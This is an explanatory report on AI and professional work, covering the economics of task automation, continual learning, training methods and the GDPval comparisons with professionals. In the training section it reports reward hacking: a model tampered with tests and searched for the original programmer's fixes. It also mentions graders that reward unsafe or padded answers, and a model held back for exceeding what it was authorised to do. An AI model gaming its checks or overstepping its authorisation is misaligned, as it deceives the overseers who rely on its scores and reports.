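The accountant in the previous section's example belongs in the top row. Short tasks made up 80% of the accountant's tasks but only 25% of the hours, so if AI did all of them, the accountant would produce at most a third more.

The calculation assumes that the remaining work stays the same size and that a person has to do it. Either assumption could be wrong. AI might shorten a client meeting by preparing better notes for it, or clients might go without the meeting if the price is low enough.

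The limit also applies to output per person, so Suleyman's distinction between tasks and jobs does not guarantee that the jobs survive. Imas gives the example of a factory whose ten workers each make one calculator a day until new technology lets each of them make ten. If people buy no more calculators than before, the factory needs only one worker. If the lower price attracts enough new buyers, it hires more.

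### When one bad step spoils the product

The bottleneck calculation measures hours but not quality. Michael Kremer modeled quality in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his model, a product's value depends on the quality of every step multiplied together, so one worthless step makes the product worthless even if every other step is perfect. Much professional work is like this. For example, a client can lose a whole deal because of one invalid clause in a critical part of the contract.

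In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb apply the idea to AI. A worker divides *h* hours among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's skill, *a*. Before automation, the worker spends equal time on every task, so output is (*ah/n*)^*n*. If the firm rents machines that do *k* of the tasks at a fixed quality, θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the remaining tasks, and output becomes θ^*k* × (*ah*/(*n − k*))^(*n − k*).

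Gans and Goldfarb call the benefit of the extra time "focus", and in their model it is large. If a machine does one task in a ten-task job, the worker has 11% more time for each of the other nine. Together, the improvements in those nine tasks multiply output by about 2.6, before accounting for how well the machine does its task. Output therefore rises even if the machine does that task only 40% as well as the worker did. Machines must perform better if they do more of the tasks. They must be at least half as good as the worker if they do five of the ten, and about 77% as good if they do nine.

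These numbers overstate the benefit of automation, because in the model quality rises in proportion to the time spent on a task. If machines did eight of the ten tasks exactly as well as the worker, the worker could spend five times as long on each of the other two, and output would rise 25-fold. But a client meeting does not become five times as good when it runs five times as long. Once extra time stops improving the remaining tasks, the worker gains less from focusing on them, and the quality of the machine's work matters more.

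The general conclusions are more believable than the numbers. Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise a worker's pay, because good work on the remaining tasks becomes more valuable. Firms may also need to automate several tasks at once to benefit, so adoption can jump even while the technology improves smoothly. If tasks depend on one another in this way, exposure figures overstate how many workers AI will displace.

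Tasks also depend on one another through the order in which people do them. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out an unbroken chain. A firm might let AI do a step that a person does better if AI also does the steps before and after it, and passing the work back and forth would cost more than the lost quality.

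The value of partly correct work depends on whether the errors spoil the rest. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on almost 5,000 simulated work requests based on O*NET tasks. It averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the right sequence of steps but made only about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. An employer who could use the correct parts and fix the rest would be fairly pleased with this, but one who needed every detail right would often have to start again. The scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now, because newer models have overtaken the one the agent used, Kimi K2.5, and because the same model wrote the scenarios and simulated the tools.

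#### The last task

Partial automation protects workers only until AI can do all their remaining tasks. Imas asks whether a firm would buy a $10 million system that automates one task. The firm would still have to pay a worker who has 19 other tasks, but it would save the whole wage if that task were the only one left. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mainly driving, than about management consultants, who analyse data, prepare presentations, advise clients and coordinate teams.

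A reader of Imas's essay argued that consultants' jobs could still vanish almost overnight after years of rising pay. The reader expects other firms and AI developers to gradually automate a consultant's tasks until, of twenty once done by humans, only one is left. Every employer would then have a strong reason to automate that one. If the reader is right, high wages for lawyers who use AI would be poor evidence that their jobs are safe, because in the model wages rise whether or not AI eventually takes over the last task.

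### Weak links across the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, extend the bottleneck argument from a job to the whole economy. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set it below one, so every task is essential and output can never exceed that of the scarcest task, which they call a "weak link".

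For example, with an elasticity of one half and two equally important tasks, total output *Y* is given by 1/*Y* = 1/*Y₁* + 1/*Y₂*. If the economy produces 10 units of each task, total output is 5. If AI then makes output of the first task unlimited, total output rises only to 10, because the economy still produces only 10 units of the second.

Jones and Tonetti use this model to explain past growth. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so an economy gains by moving tasks from people to machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, they would have lost 87% of their growth up to 2023 in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain. Better machines for the same tasks soon add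 little because the weak links limit output, which is a reason to expect little from AI that only gets better at tasks it can already do.

The model's forecasts depend heavily on the speed of automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes and modeled incomes become infinite around 2060. Even then, the explosion happens only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

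Jones and Tonetti admit that some of their measurements are shaky. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks businesses had automated each year, and called this step "heroic". They also assume that firms automate tasks with above-average labour costs first, and that the list of tasks never changes. The last assumption may make the weak-link effect look stronger than it is, because firms can sometimes redesign production to avoid a human step. Imas mentions "dark warehouses", which are designed for machines from the start and have very few people inside.

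Critics have mostly attacked the timing. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor responds to a talk by Jones. The blogger expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considered. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Historical data cannot settle this, because they cover how quickly firms automated tasks with tractors and ordinary software, while the optimists expect AI to do the tasks that those machines could not. Someone who believes that AI will soon do every office task can accept the weak-links model and still expect explosive growth, at least once robots can do the physical work too.

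### What a professional does besides the tasks

Professionals spend much of their time defining their tasks, which the models treat as already defined. A client may ask a lawyer for a contract to sell a business when a loan would solve the real problem, and a good lawyer finds that out before drafting anything. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes a similar point about research, where people still decide which matrix to invert even though computers do the inversion very quickly.

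Somerstep and colleagues tested a simple version of this skill. They removed important details from about 3,200 of their work requests, so that the agent had to ask a simulated user for them. Most often the agent asked for only some of the missing details, yet it frequently completed the workflow anyway, apparently by inferring the rest. Guessing can spare the client a question, but if the guess is wrong, the agent may produce competent work that the client didn't want.

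Professionals also know things about their organisation that nobody has written down. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example, in which an agent answers 40 questions about a company database with confusing labels, where electronics prices are in cents and most others are in dollars. A new employee might get the first answer wrong, hear about the mistake and never repeat it. Real offices have thousands of such facts, including which manager must approve a payment and which client hates phone calls.

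Dealing with people is harder to separate from the rest of the job. Imas expects consultants to spend the time AI saves them on reassuring clients and winning support from the departments that must carry out a plan. AI can write a reassuring email, but a department head may cooperate because of years of favours and trust. Some clients will also want a person to be legally responsible for the advice.

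### Can AI learn on the job?

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that the main thing AI systems lack is continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after release. Patel hosts a podcast about AI and had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to make models help produce it. He rated their work on tidying transcripts and choosing clips 5 out of 10, and it bothered him that they never improved. His human editors noticed small things about the audience and his taste and became extremely good, while a model that picked up his style during a session lost it when the session ended.

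Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After each one fails, the teacher writes better instructions for the next. No set of instructions would be good enough, because people learn the saxophone by playing it. He predicted that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He was disagreeing with Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who expected that even without further progress, companies would automate white-collar tasks within five years by collecting data on each kind.

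A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally fix the weights before release, and updating them afterwards is technically difficult. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, training a model on new material tends to overwrite what it already knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

In December 2025 Patel added that the developers' spending suggested they did not expect a quick solution. They were paying to train models in skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, which he thought would be pointless if models could soon learn them at work. This argument is weaker than his first. Accountancy firms hire people who have already studied accounting, even though they will also learn on the job, because it would be wasteful for every client to teach them the basics.

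#### The replies to Patel

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel.

One proposed solution is to leave the weights unchanged and have the model learn from its context, the text it can take into account at one time. Models can already do this. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel considers the argument that, since employers often say new staff need six months to become productive, perhaps a model could keep six months of work in its context. He objects that the text would keep growing with every lesson, which is impractical, and that the lessons would be lost unless they eventually reached the weights.

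Asawa and colleagues found some support for both sides. They gave AI systems sequences of related problems in six fields, including software engineering and sales forecasting, and compared each system with a version whose memory was erased after each problem. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement with its full history in context, and 18.2% when it relied on its own notes instead. Products designed to manage memory did no better than keeping the full history in context. Some systems also failed to correct early mistakes despite feedback, which is a serious fault in an office where the rules change. The models date from the first half of 2026, so the newest ones may do better.

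The evidence for written notes has improved since then. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether models get better at an obscure board game over ten attempts. Once earlier play has dropped out of context, notes are their only way of keeping specific information. In July 2026, practice made no measurable difference or made the scores worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten attempts than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra's average score is higher than the median human player's. An outside audit found that agents' notes were often contradictory and full of irrelevant anecdotes, so better note-taking might raise the scores further. But Epoch AI found that extending practice from ten attempts to eighteen made little difference, whereas people keep improving at a profession for years.

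Experience may save an agent time without improving its final work. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents a series of machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its files and history between problems, while another started afresh each time. After a quarter of the time, the experienced copies led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five experienced copies were still ahead. Qin and colleagues conclude that retaining experience and using it well are separate abilities. The short problems may have hidden some of the benefit, because a fresh agent could catch up within half an hour, while a new employee on a six-month project could not catch up that quickly.

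Putting new knowledge into a model's weights is still at the research stage. In October 2026 Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented a method that alternates between use and offline "sleep". Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains that the model first holds new information in temporary memory. During sleep it moves that information into fresh parameters, to avoid overwriting older knowledge, and then trains on examples it generates itself. In one test a model learned to translate a series of unfamiliar languages and forgot almost none of what it had learned of the earlier ones. This is progress against catastrophic forgetting, but learning a language from examples is easier to measure than learning how a particular client likes to work.

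AI also has an advantage over employees, because many copies of a model can share what each one learns. Patel himself expects this to make AI enormously powerful once continual learning works, with one system in effect learning every job at once. The advantage is greatest for knowledge that is useful everywhere, such as how to handle a new tax form. It is smaller for an office's unwritten rules, which are of little use elsewhere. Confidentiality also limits sharing, since a law firm would not want a model to carry lessons from its files to a competitor. Even without shared learning, copying reduces how much each system needs to learn. A reply to Patel on LessWrong, *dwarkesh patel on continual learning*, points out that once a user works out how to make AI do something, the problem stays solved.

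By late 2026, Patel's complaint that users are stuck with the abilities a model has on release was no longer accurate. The best systems improve with practice if they can keep notes, and ARC Prize found that Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than people need. But these experiments last for hours or cover a few dozen related problems, and they do not show an AI system improving over six months as a good new employee does. Douglas's prediction for 2026 therefore looks too optimistic. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and this year's progress makes that date look cautious. A lack of continual learning is probably not the main obstacle in short, self-contained tasks, where a model can receive everything it needs at the start, but it is much more likely to be the main obstacle in work with one client or employer that lasts for months.

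### What a system would need

Suleyman's definition asks only for most of the tasks, so a system could meet it without everything on this list. An employer who wanted to do without the professional would need a system that could:

- do nearly all of the hours in the job, including the long tasks, because whatever is left limits output
- do every essential step well enough, or recognise a step it cannot do and pass it to a person in time
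- produce work that people can check quickly, or that is reliable enough to need little checking
- find out what the client needs and ask for missing information before starting
- learn the organisation's unwritten rules and stop following them when they change
- improve over months without losing earlier skills or revealing one client's secrets to another
- decide which task to do next and when the work is finished
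- gain the cooperation of colleagues and clients, with a person or company answerable for the result
- cost less than the professional, including the cost of setting it up and supervising it

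## How models are trained to do professional work

A model learns professional work in two main stages. Developers first train it to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge. They then have it practise tasks and adjust it to produce more work like the attempts that score well. Practice works best when a computer can mark the results, which is a large part of why AI became good at programming before law or consulting. In law and consulting, developers have to find another way to mark the work.

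### From reading to practice

In the first stage, pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text, and training adjusts its weights to make the right token more likely. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the reasoning model that Microsoft released in June, describes pretraining the model on 30 trillion tokens from web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news, followed by another 3.55 trillion with more emphasis on science, mathematics and programming. A model has to learn a good deal about leases to predict the next line of one. But pretraining doesn't teach it how to behave towards a client or how to carry out a long task.

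The model learns those things in the second stage, through reinforcement learning. It makes many attempts at the same task, a grader scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average. Microsoft's model first made 16 attempts at a problem. If none succeeded, or more than 80% did, the system dropped the problem, because the model learns little from attempts that all get similar scores. Otherwise, the model went on to make 128.

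Generating these attempts takes a lot of computing power. In Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning run, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips generated attempts and the other 768 updated the model.

Microsoft trained three specialist models this way: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming; one for software engineering and tool use; and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model on examples of the specialists' work and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning.

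### Why code came first

A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a computer can score thousands of attempts without anyone reading them. AI researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward. Mathematics problems with a known answer also provide one.

Programmers had also left AI developers an enormous supply of practice material. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, a proposed change often comes with a description of the problem it fixes and tests that show whether the fix works. Microsoft AI started with 102 million of these proposals. It kept those that had been accepted, included tests and were linked to a reported problem, then rebuilt the software as it stood before each fix. The model had to make the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. After discarding projects that would not run or had unreliable tests, Microsoft had 265,617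 usable problems. Accountancy has nothing comparable, because firms keep their clients' spreadsheets confidential, and a finished set of accounts doesn't come with a program that tests it.

Even these tests did not always measure what Microsoft wanted. The model sometimes searched the internet or the project's stored history for the original programmer's fix, and sometimes tampered with the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, or raising the score without doing the intended work. Microsoft restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading, but it acknowledged that some forms of tampering remain hard to prevent.

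### Simulated workplaces

To teach models office work, developers build simulated workplaces where some results can still be checked. Microsoft AI generated more than 150 of them, with about 130,000 tasks in areas such as travel booking and inventory management. Language models used a plain description of a workplace to write the software tools, fill a database with invented records and make up user requests. If a user asks to move a flight to Tuesday, for example, a grader can check the database to see whether the booking has moved. An AI grader also divided tasks into smaller parts and scored each part.

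An invented workplace often had more than 50 tools, so the model had to learn which to use. Microsoft included some requests that needed no tool, because models tend to use tools unnecessarily. These exercises are useful practice for routine office work, but an invented company lacks the unwritten rules of a real one.

OpenAI's announcements describe the aims of its professional training more than the methods. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-6 Astra's improvement at office work to "targeted training for professional environments", and it trained the model to leave out background that a document doesn't need. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI trained the November version to follow the conventions of law, sales, finance and accounting in its slides, spreadsheets and documents. Axios reported that GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run, which used more than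 100,000 chips, and that it was the first OpenAI model supervised in significant part by other models.

### What the harness adds

A trained model only produces text, so it needs a harness to act on anything. The harness gives the model a list of tools, and the model writes a request to use one, such as opening a file. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next step. In Microsoft's training, this loop continued until the model stopped requesting tools or reached a limit on time, steps or text. Training therefore uses much the same loop as the model's later work.

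The tools OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra include web search, file search, a program for running code and control of a computer's screen. Astra also keeps searchable notes, which replace an older form of memory that summarised a session whenever the text grew too long and could lose details such as why an earlier repair had failed. OpenAI also lets employers use the harness to restrict the model to approved websites and to require a person's permission before it does anything consequential.

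### Marking work that has no answer key

No test can establish that a business strategy is wise or a legal argument persuasive, so developers rely on substitutes. Microsoft AI used several at once.

One substitute is human preference. Microsoft paid people to score competing answers from 1 to 5, then trained a second model to predict their scores. This "reward model" could grade far more answers than people could read. But people may prefer an answer for the wrong reasons. When Microsoft checked answers that broke its safety policy, it found that the reward model had given 87.8% of them at least 3 out of 5.

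Another grading method is a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI grader applies to each attempt. Rubrics are more specific than a general preference and easier to change. But Microsoft found that they encouraged long, heavily formatted answers, so it penalised answers outside a normal range of length. For writing style, a choice between major, minor and no problems worked better than detailed rubrics, partly because it was harder for the model to exploit.

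Microsoft also used conversations from its consumer Copilot app, after removing personal information and excluding people who had opted out. It used these realistic requests to train the model in honesty and style. But people mostly ask a consumer chatbot for everyday help, so the conversations are a limited guide to professional work such as accounting.

For factual questions, Microsoft prepared reference answers and scored confidence as well as accuracy. A confident correct answer earned the most points, a confident wrong one lost the most, and declining to answer was neutral. This scoring addresses the misplaced confidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues found in their experiment on news sources, but only where someone can establish the right answer in advance. It would be harder to apply to advice on whether a client should sell a business.

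Much of this material comes from people AI companies pay through outside suppliers. Microsoft bought science and programming problems, along with preference ratings from several vendors, and used instructions written by experts to teach its model to follow complicated requirements. Raters from general and professional backgrounds, managed by the data-labelling company Surge AI, compared the finished model with its rivals. The need for expert time limits this kind of training. A computer can run a program's tests a million times at little cost, but someone who knows tax law has to write a tax rubric and may have to rewrite it when the law changes.

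### A worked example

Suppose a tenant asks a law firm whether it can leave its office lease early. A lawyer writes a rubric worth 100 points, and an AI grader uses it to mark three drafts of the advice.

| Requirement | Points available | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the clause that allows the tenant to leave | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Calculates the cost of leaving | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
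| Answers the landlord's likely objections | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Cites only real cases | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Follows the firm's template | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** | **75** | **55** |

Dividing each total by 100 gives rewards of 1.00, 0.75 and 0.55. Microsoft's method then subtracts the group's average, about 0.77, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. This gives +1.27 for Draft A, −0.09 for Draft B and −1.18 for Draft C. Training makes the model more likely to write like Draft A and much less likely to write like Draft C.

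Draft B cites a case that doesn't exist, but it still beats Draft C because its other strengths make up for the invented case. Developers can prevent this with a gate, a requirement that an attempt must meet before anything else counts. If citing an invented case reduces the whole score to zero, the results become +1.18 for Draft A, −1.26 for Draft B and +0.08 for Draft C.

But suppose Draft C also warned the tenant, correctly, to give notice by Friday or stay for another five years. The lawyer forgot to put the deadline in the rubric, so Draft C earned no points for the warning and Draft A kept its perfect score without one. A tenant who followed Draft A could miss the deadline and owe five years' rent. The lawyer could add the deadline once someone noticed the problem, but a rubric covers only what its author thinks to include, and training repeats the author's mistakes on a large scale.

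Microsoft AI used safety as a gate, so an unsafe answer got the minimum score however well written it was. *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* says the company also treated unnecessary refusals as defects, which matters to a lawyer who has to ask about fraud. For some other requests, the company counted a less important criterion only when attempts tied on the more important ones.

Test designers use gates too. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark based on assignments from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. On the benchmark's main measure, work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero.

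A score for the finished document also doesn't measure how the model behaved while producing it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because it was not good enough at doing only what it was authorised to do.

### Will other professions follow code?

Suleyman expects them to. He told Decoder that Microsoft was building a "hill-climbing machine" that could improve a model against any objective the company chose, and that each tenfold increase in computing power would bring further gains. His interviewer, whose background is in law, thought the comparison with coding didn't hold in other fields. He said that a judge doesn't validate legal writing the way a computer validates code, and that a lawyer who gets it wrong can end up in jail.

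Suleyman replied that code is harder to check than it looks. A program may run but be hard to extend, or may not be the app the customer wanted, and assessing this takes aesthetic and commercial judgement. He also said that conversation has no automatic test, yet chatbots had become good at it by learning from their users.

He is right about code. Passing tests is only part of good engineering, yet models trained largely on tests have become useful to engineers. The comparison with conversation is weaker. Someone who asks a chatbot for a restaurant finds out that evening whether the suggestion was good, but people hire lawyers because they cannot judge legal advice themselves. A court's verdict may come years later, and a good brief can lose because the facts were against the client. A developer who trained a model on verdicts would get few scores, all late and many misleading.

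The interviewer's argument also has limits, because a program can check parts of legal work. It can look up whether a cited case exists and whether a quotation matches the judgment, just as it can check that the columns in an accountant's spreadsheet add up. Developers could automate those checks and have experts mark the rest. The hardest part to mark would be deciding what the client most needs to know, which is where the rubric for the lease failed.

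Training on checkable tasks might also improve a model's work on other tasks, in which case developers would need fewer rubrics. Microsoft AI reported a limited result of this kind. When it added mathematics, science and competitive programming problems to the training of its specialist model for software and tools, the model improved at software engineering and tool use. But practice with software and tools neither helped nor harmed its answers to the science and mathematics problems.

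This is modest support for Suleyman. Reasoning learned from mathematics could plausibly help with a tax question, but software engineering and tool use are also mostly checkable, so the result doesn't show that the benefit extends to legal or commercial judgement. Microsoft trained a separate specialist for helpfulness rather than relying on transfer. It also had to keep some mathematics and coding problems in the final round, which concentrated on safety and style, because the model's reasoning otherwise slowly got worse.

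The steady gains Microsoft charted at the start of its report were in competition mathematics, competitive programming and software repair, all of which a computer can grade. More computing power lets a model make more attempts, but it doesn't fix a rubric that omits a requirement such as the deadline. If the grader is poor, more practice could make the model better at satisfying it without improving the work.

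Still, models are quickly getting better at legal work. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* reports that GPT-6 Astra met every requirement on 4.6% of the assignments in Harvey's own benchmark, while GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months later, did so on 14.6%. Suleyman therefore seems right that AI can improve at work that has no automatic test. But OpenAI had trained the newer model specifically in professional conventions, so the improvement doesn't show that computing power alone would have been enough.

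### One general model or one for each profession?

Developers can adapt a model to a profession by training it further or by adding instructions and tools. OpenAI has tried both in law. OpenAI's *Harvey* describes an early partnership in which OpenAI and the company Harvey custom-trained a model on case law. Astra for Law, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, instead uses the general model with added instructions for legal research and writing, and a search index that now covers more than 310 million web addresses. The change fits the view, which Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder* attributes to OpenAI executives, that "the model alone is no longer the product".

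The legal additions help most when the model has to find the law itself. Mint's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law in US* reported that in OpenAI's own test of 200 research questions, Astra for Law answered 54% correctly, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search. The additions made less difference on Harvey's assignments, which depend heavily on facts in documents supplied to the model. According to OpenAI, the legal configuration raised GPT-6.2 Astra's result on these from 14.6% to 16.2%, while the newer general model had added ten points. The gain was larger on a version of the benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, from 18 to 25 of 120 assignments. The configuration also halved seriously misleading false claims, from 0.06 to 0.03 per assignment.

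These results favour a strong general model with professional tools over a separate model for each profession, at least in law, where most of the important sources are public. A company that owns private material may disagree. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, introduced its own model in August, based on its content.

The case for a separate model is stronger in medicine, because hospitals cannot put patients' records in a public search index. Suleyman told Decoder that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, a large American non-profit hospital group, would train a health model from scratch on the clinic's records, which follow patients over time. The clinic would use the model in its own hospitals.

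Such a model could succeed commercially without bringing Microsoft closer to professional-grade AGI, which has to be a single system that works across professions. Astra for Law fits that goal better because the same underlying model can also prepare accounts.

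## Side-by-side comparisons with human professionals

Harvey's legal benchmark scores a model against a list of requirements, but a client would also want to know whether a lawyer would have done better. Researchers can test this by giving a professional and an AI system the same assignment and asking another professional to compare the results. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval makes this comparison for 44 occupations. In OpenAI's last published results, from April 2026, the best model's work was rated as good as or better than the professional's in 84.9% of comparisons. Medical researchers have run similar comparisons between AI systems and doctors.

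### How OpenAI built GDPval

OpenAI released *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) in September 2025 and named it after gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, finance, health care and government. They then chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, up to five per sector. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classified at least 60% of its O*NET tasks as digital, weighted by importance, frequency and relevance. People in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

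The full list, in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), includes three of the four professions that Suleyman named in February (lawyers, accountants and project managers) but not the fourth, marketing staff. It also includes nurses, pharmacists and police supervisors, who do much of their most important work away from a computer. GDPval covers only their computer work, so a good score in nursing means that a model writes good care plans, not that it can look after patients.

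Professionals wrote the 1,320 tasks from work they had done in their jobs. They had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average. OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten. For each task, the writer prepared a request, attached any files a colleague would need and produced the finished work. Other experts then reviewed each task about five times on average. Half the tasks take a professional four hours or less, but the longest takes 605 hours.

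OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and Patwardhan and colleagues used these to compare models with people. The 220 tasks involve 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities but only 208 of 1,470 specific tasks, or 14%. A model could therefore win every comparison in an occupation without being tested on most of the work people in that occupation do. This is a serious gap because Suleyman defines the goal as doing most of a professional's tasks.

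### One task, from brief to verdict

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one of the public tasks in full. In it, an audio technician for a touring band must draw a one-page stage plot, a diagram that shows the crew at each venue where to put the equipment.

The brief describes the needs of five musicians. The two singers hear themselves through earpieces but also want monitors, the floor loudspeakers that face the performers. The drummer also sings, dislikes earpieces and wants a monitor at about ten o'clock. The bass player needs a microphone for talking between songs, and connections for an accordion and an acoustic guitar. The plot must have the front of the stage at the bottom of the page and numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top. The technician must also number the monitors anticlockwise from stage right.

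A correct plot has four microphones, two connection boxes, five monitors and two earpiece feeds. The easiest serious mistake is to swap left and right. "Stage right" means the performers' right as they face the audience, which is the left side of this page. A model that put stage right on the right of the page would give the crew a mirror image of the band's layout.

In GDPval, another audio technician receives the brief and two unlabelled PDFs, one from the model and one from the professional who wrote the task. The technician decides which is better or whether they are equally good. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt every task three times and had three experts grade each attempt, so a model would receive nine verdicts on its stage plots. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

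Suppose a model's first plot is correct and tidy, its second has labels that overlap slightly, and its third shows the stage in mirror image. If all three graders rate the first plot as equal to the professional's and the other two as worse, the model scores 33%. The overlapping labels lower the score by the same amount as the reversed stage, although a crew could easily work with them.

The grading was not always fully blind. OpenAI removed the models' names from the files, but its own models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader who recognised an AI system's style might have judged its work more harshly or more kindly.

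### From 47.6% to 84.9%

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the original study, at just under 50%. Fortune (2025) reported GPT-5.2's score that December, and the latest scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Model | Win-or-tie rate | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | September 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | December 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | April 2026 |
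| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | April 2026 |

This is a rise of 37 points in seven months. OpenAI runs the benchmark and sells the top-scoring model, which is a reason for caution, though it also published a first round that a competitor won. Small differences in the table mean little. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly below the cheaper standard GPT-5.5.

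Some of the improvement probably came from better presentation. In the original study, more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues added instructions telling the model to convert each page to an image and check it before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the PowerPoint figure fell to 64%, and graders preferred the model's work 5 percentage points more often. Formatting is part of professional work, but improving it does not make a model better at law. OpenAI also raised GPT-5's score with extra training, so later scores may partly reflect training on this type of assignment.

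OpenAI then stopped featuring the figure. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from the July launch, includes results from a version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis but no win-or-tie rate against professionals. GDPval was also "notably absent" from the GPT-6 Astra launch in September, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. The omission is odd because GDPval was the company's most direct evidence that its models could match professionals. The most likely explanation is that models already scored 85% on the test, which left little room to show progress.

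OpenAI now has an internal successor, GDPval v2, which uses longer and more complex workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while producing 22% fewer tokens, and that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than its predecessor. The longer projects address one of the original's main weaknesses. But outsiders cannot inspect the tasks, and a gain over an earlier model doesn't show how either model compares with human professionals.

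### How to read the win-or-tie rate

GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9% includes ties with professionals as well as wins. Epoch AI lists wins separately from wins plus ties, and the two can differ greatly. A model that won 60 comparisons out of 100, tied 25 and lost 15 would score 85%, as would one that won 5, tied 80 and lost 15. The difference hardly matters for Suleyman's goal, because a system that ties with professionals is doing professional-grade work, but it matters for OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform people.

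Because ties count toward the win-or-tie rate, a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If graders compared two equally good accountants and called 20% of the comparisons ties, each accountant would win 40% and have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6%, was therefore clearly behind the professionals. GPT-5.5, at 84.9%, would be behind only if graders had called more than about 70% of the comparisons ties, which is unlikely.

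The professionals in GDPval were also more accomplished than Suleyman's "regular professional". OpenAI looked for people with a record of promotion and recognition, and they had an average of 14 years' experience. On assignments of this kind, the best models of early 2026 had therefore probably passed the level Suleyman described.

The verdicts are less certain than the decimal places in the results make them seem. When two experts graded the same work, their agreement averaged 71%, on a measure that gives half credit if one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Graders who picked winners at random would average 50%. Much of this disagreement averages out over the nearly 2,000 comparisons for each model, but a single verdict is weak evidence about a piece of work.

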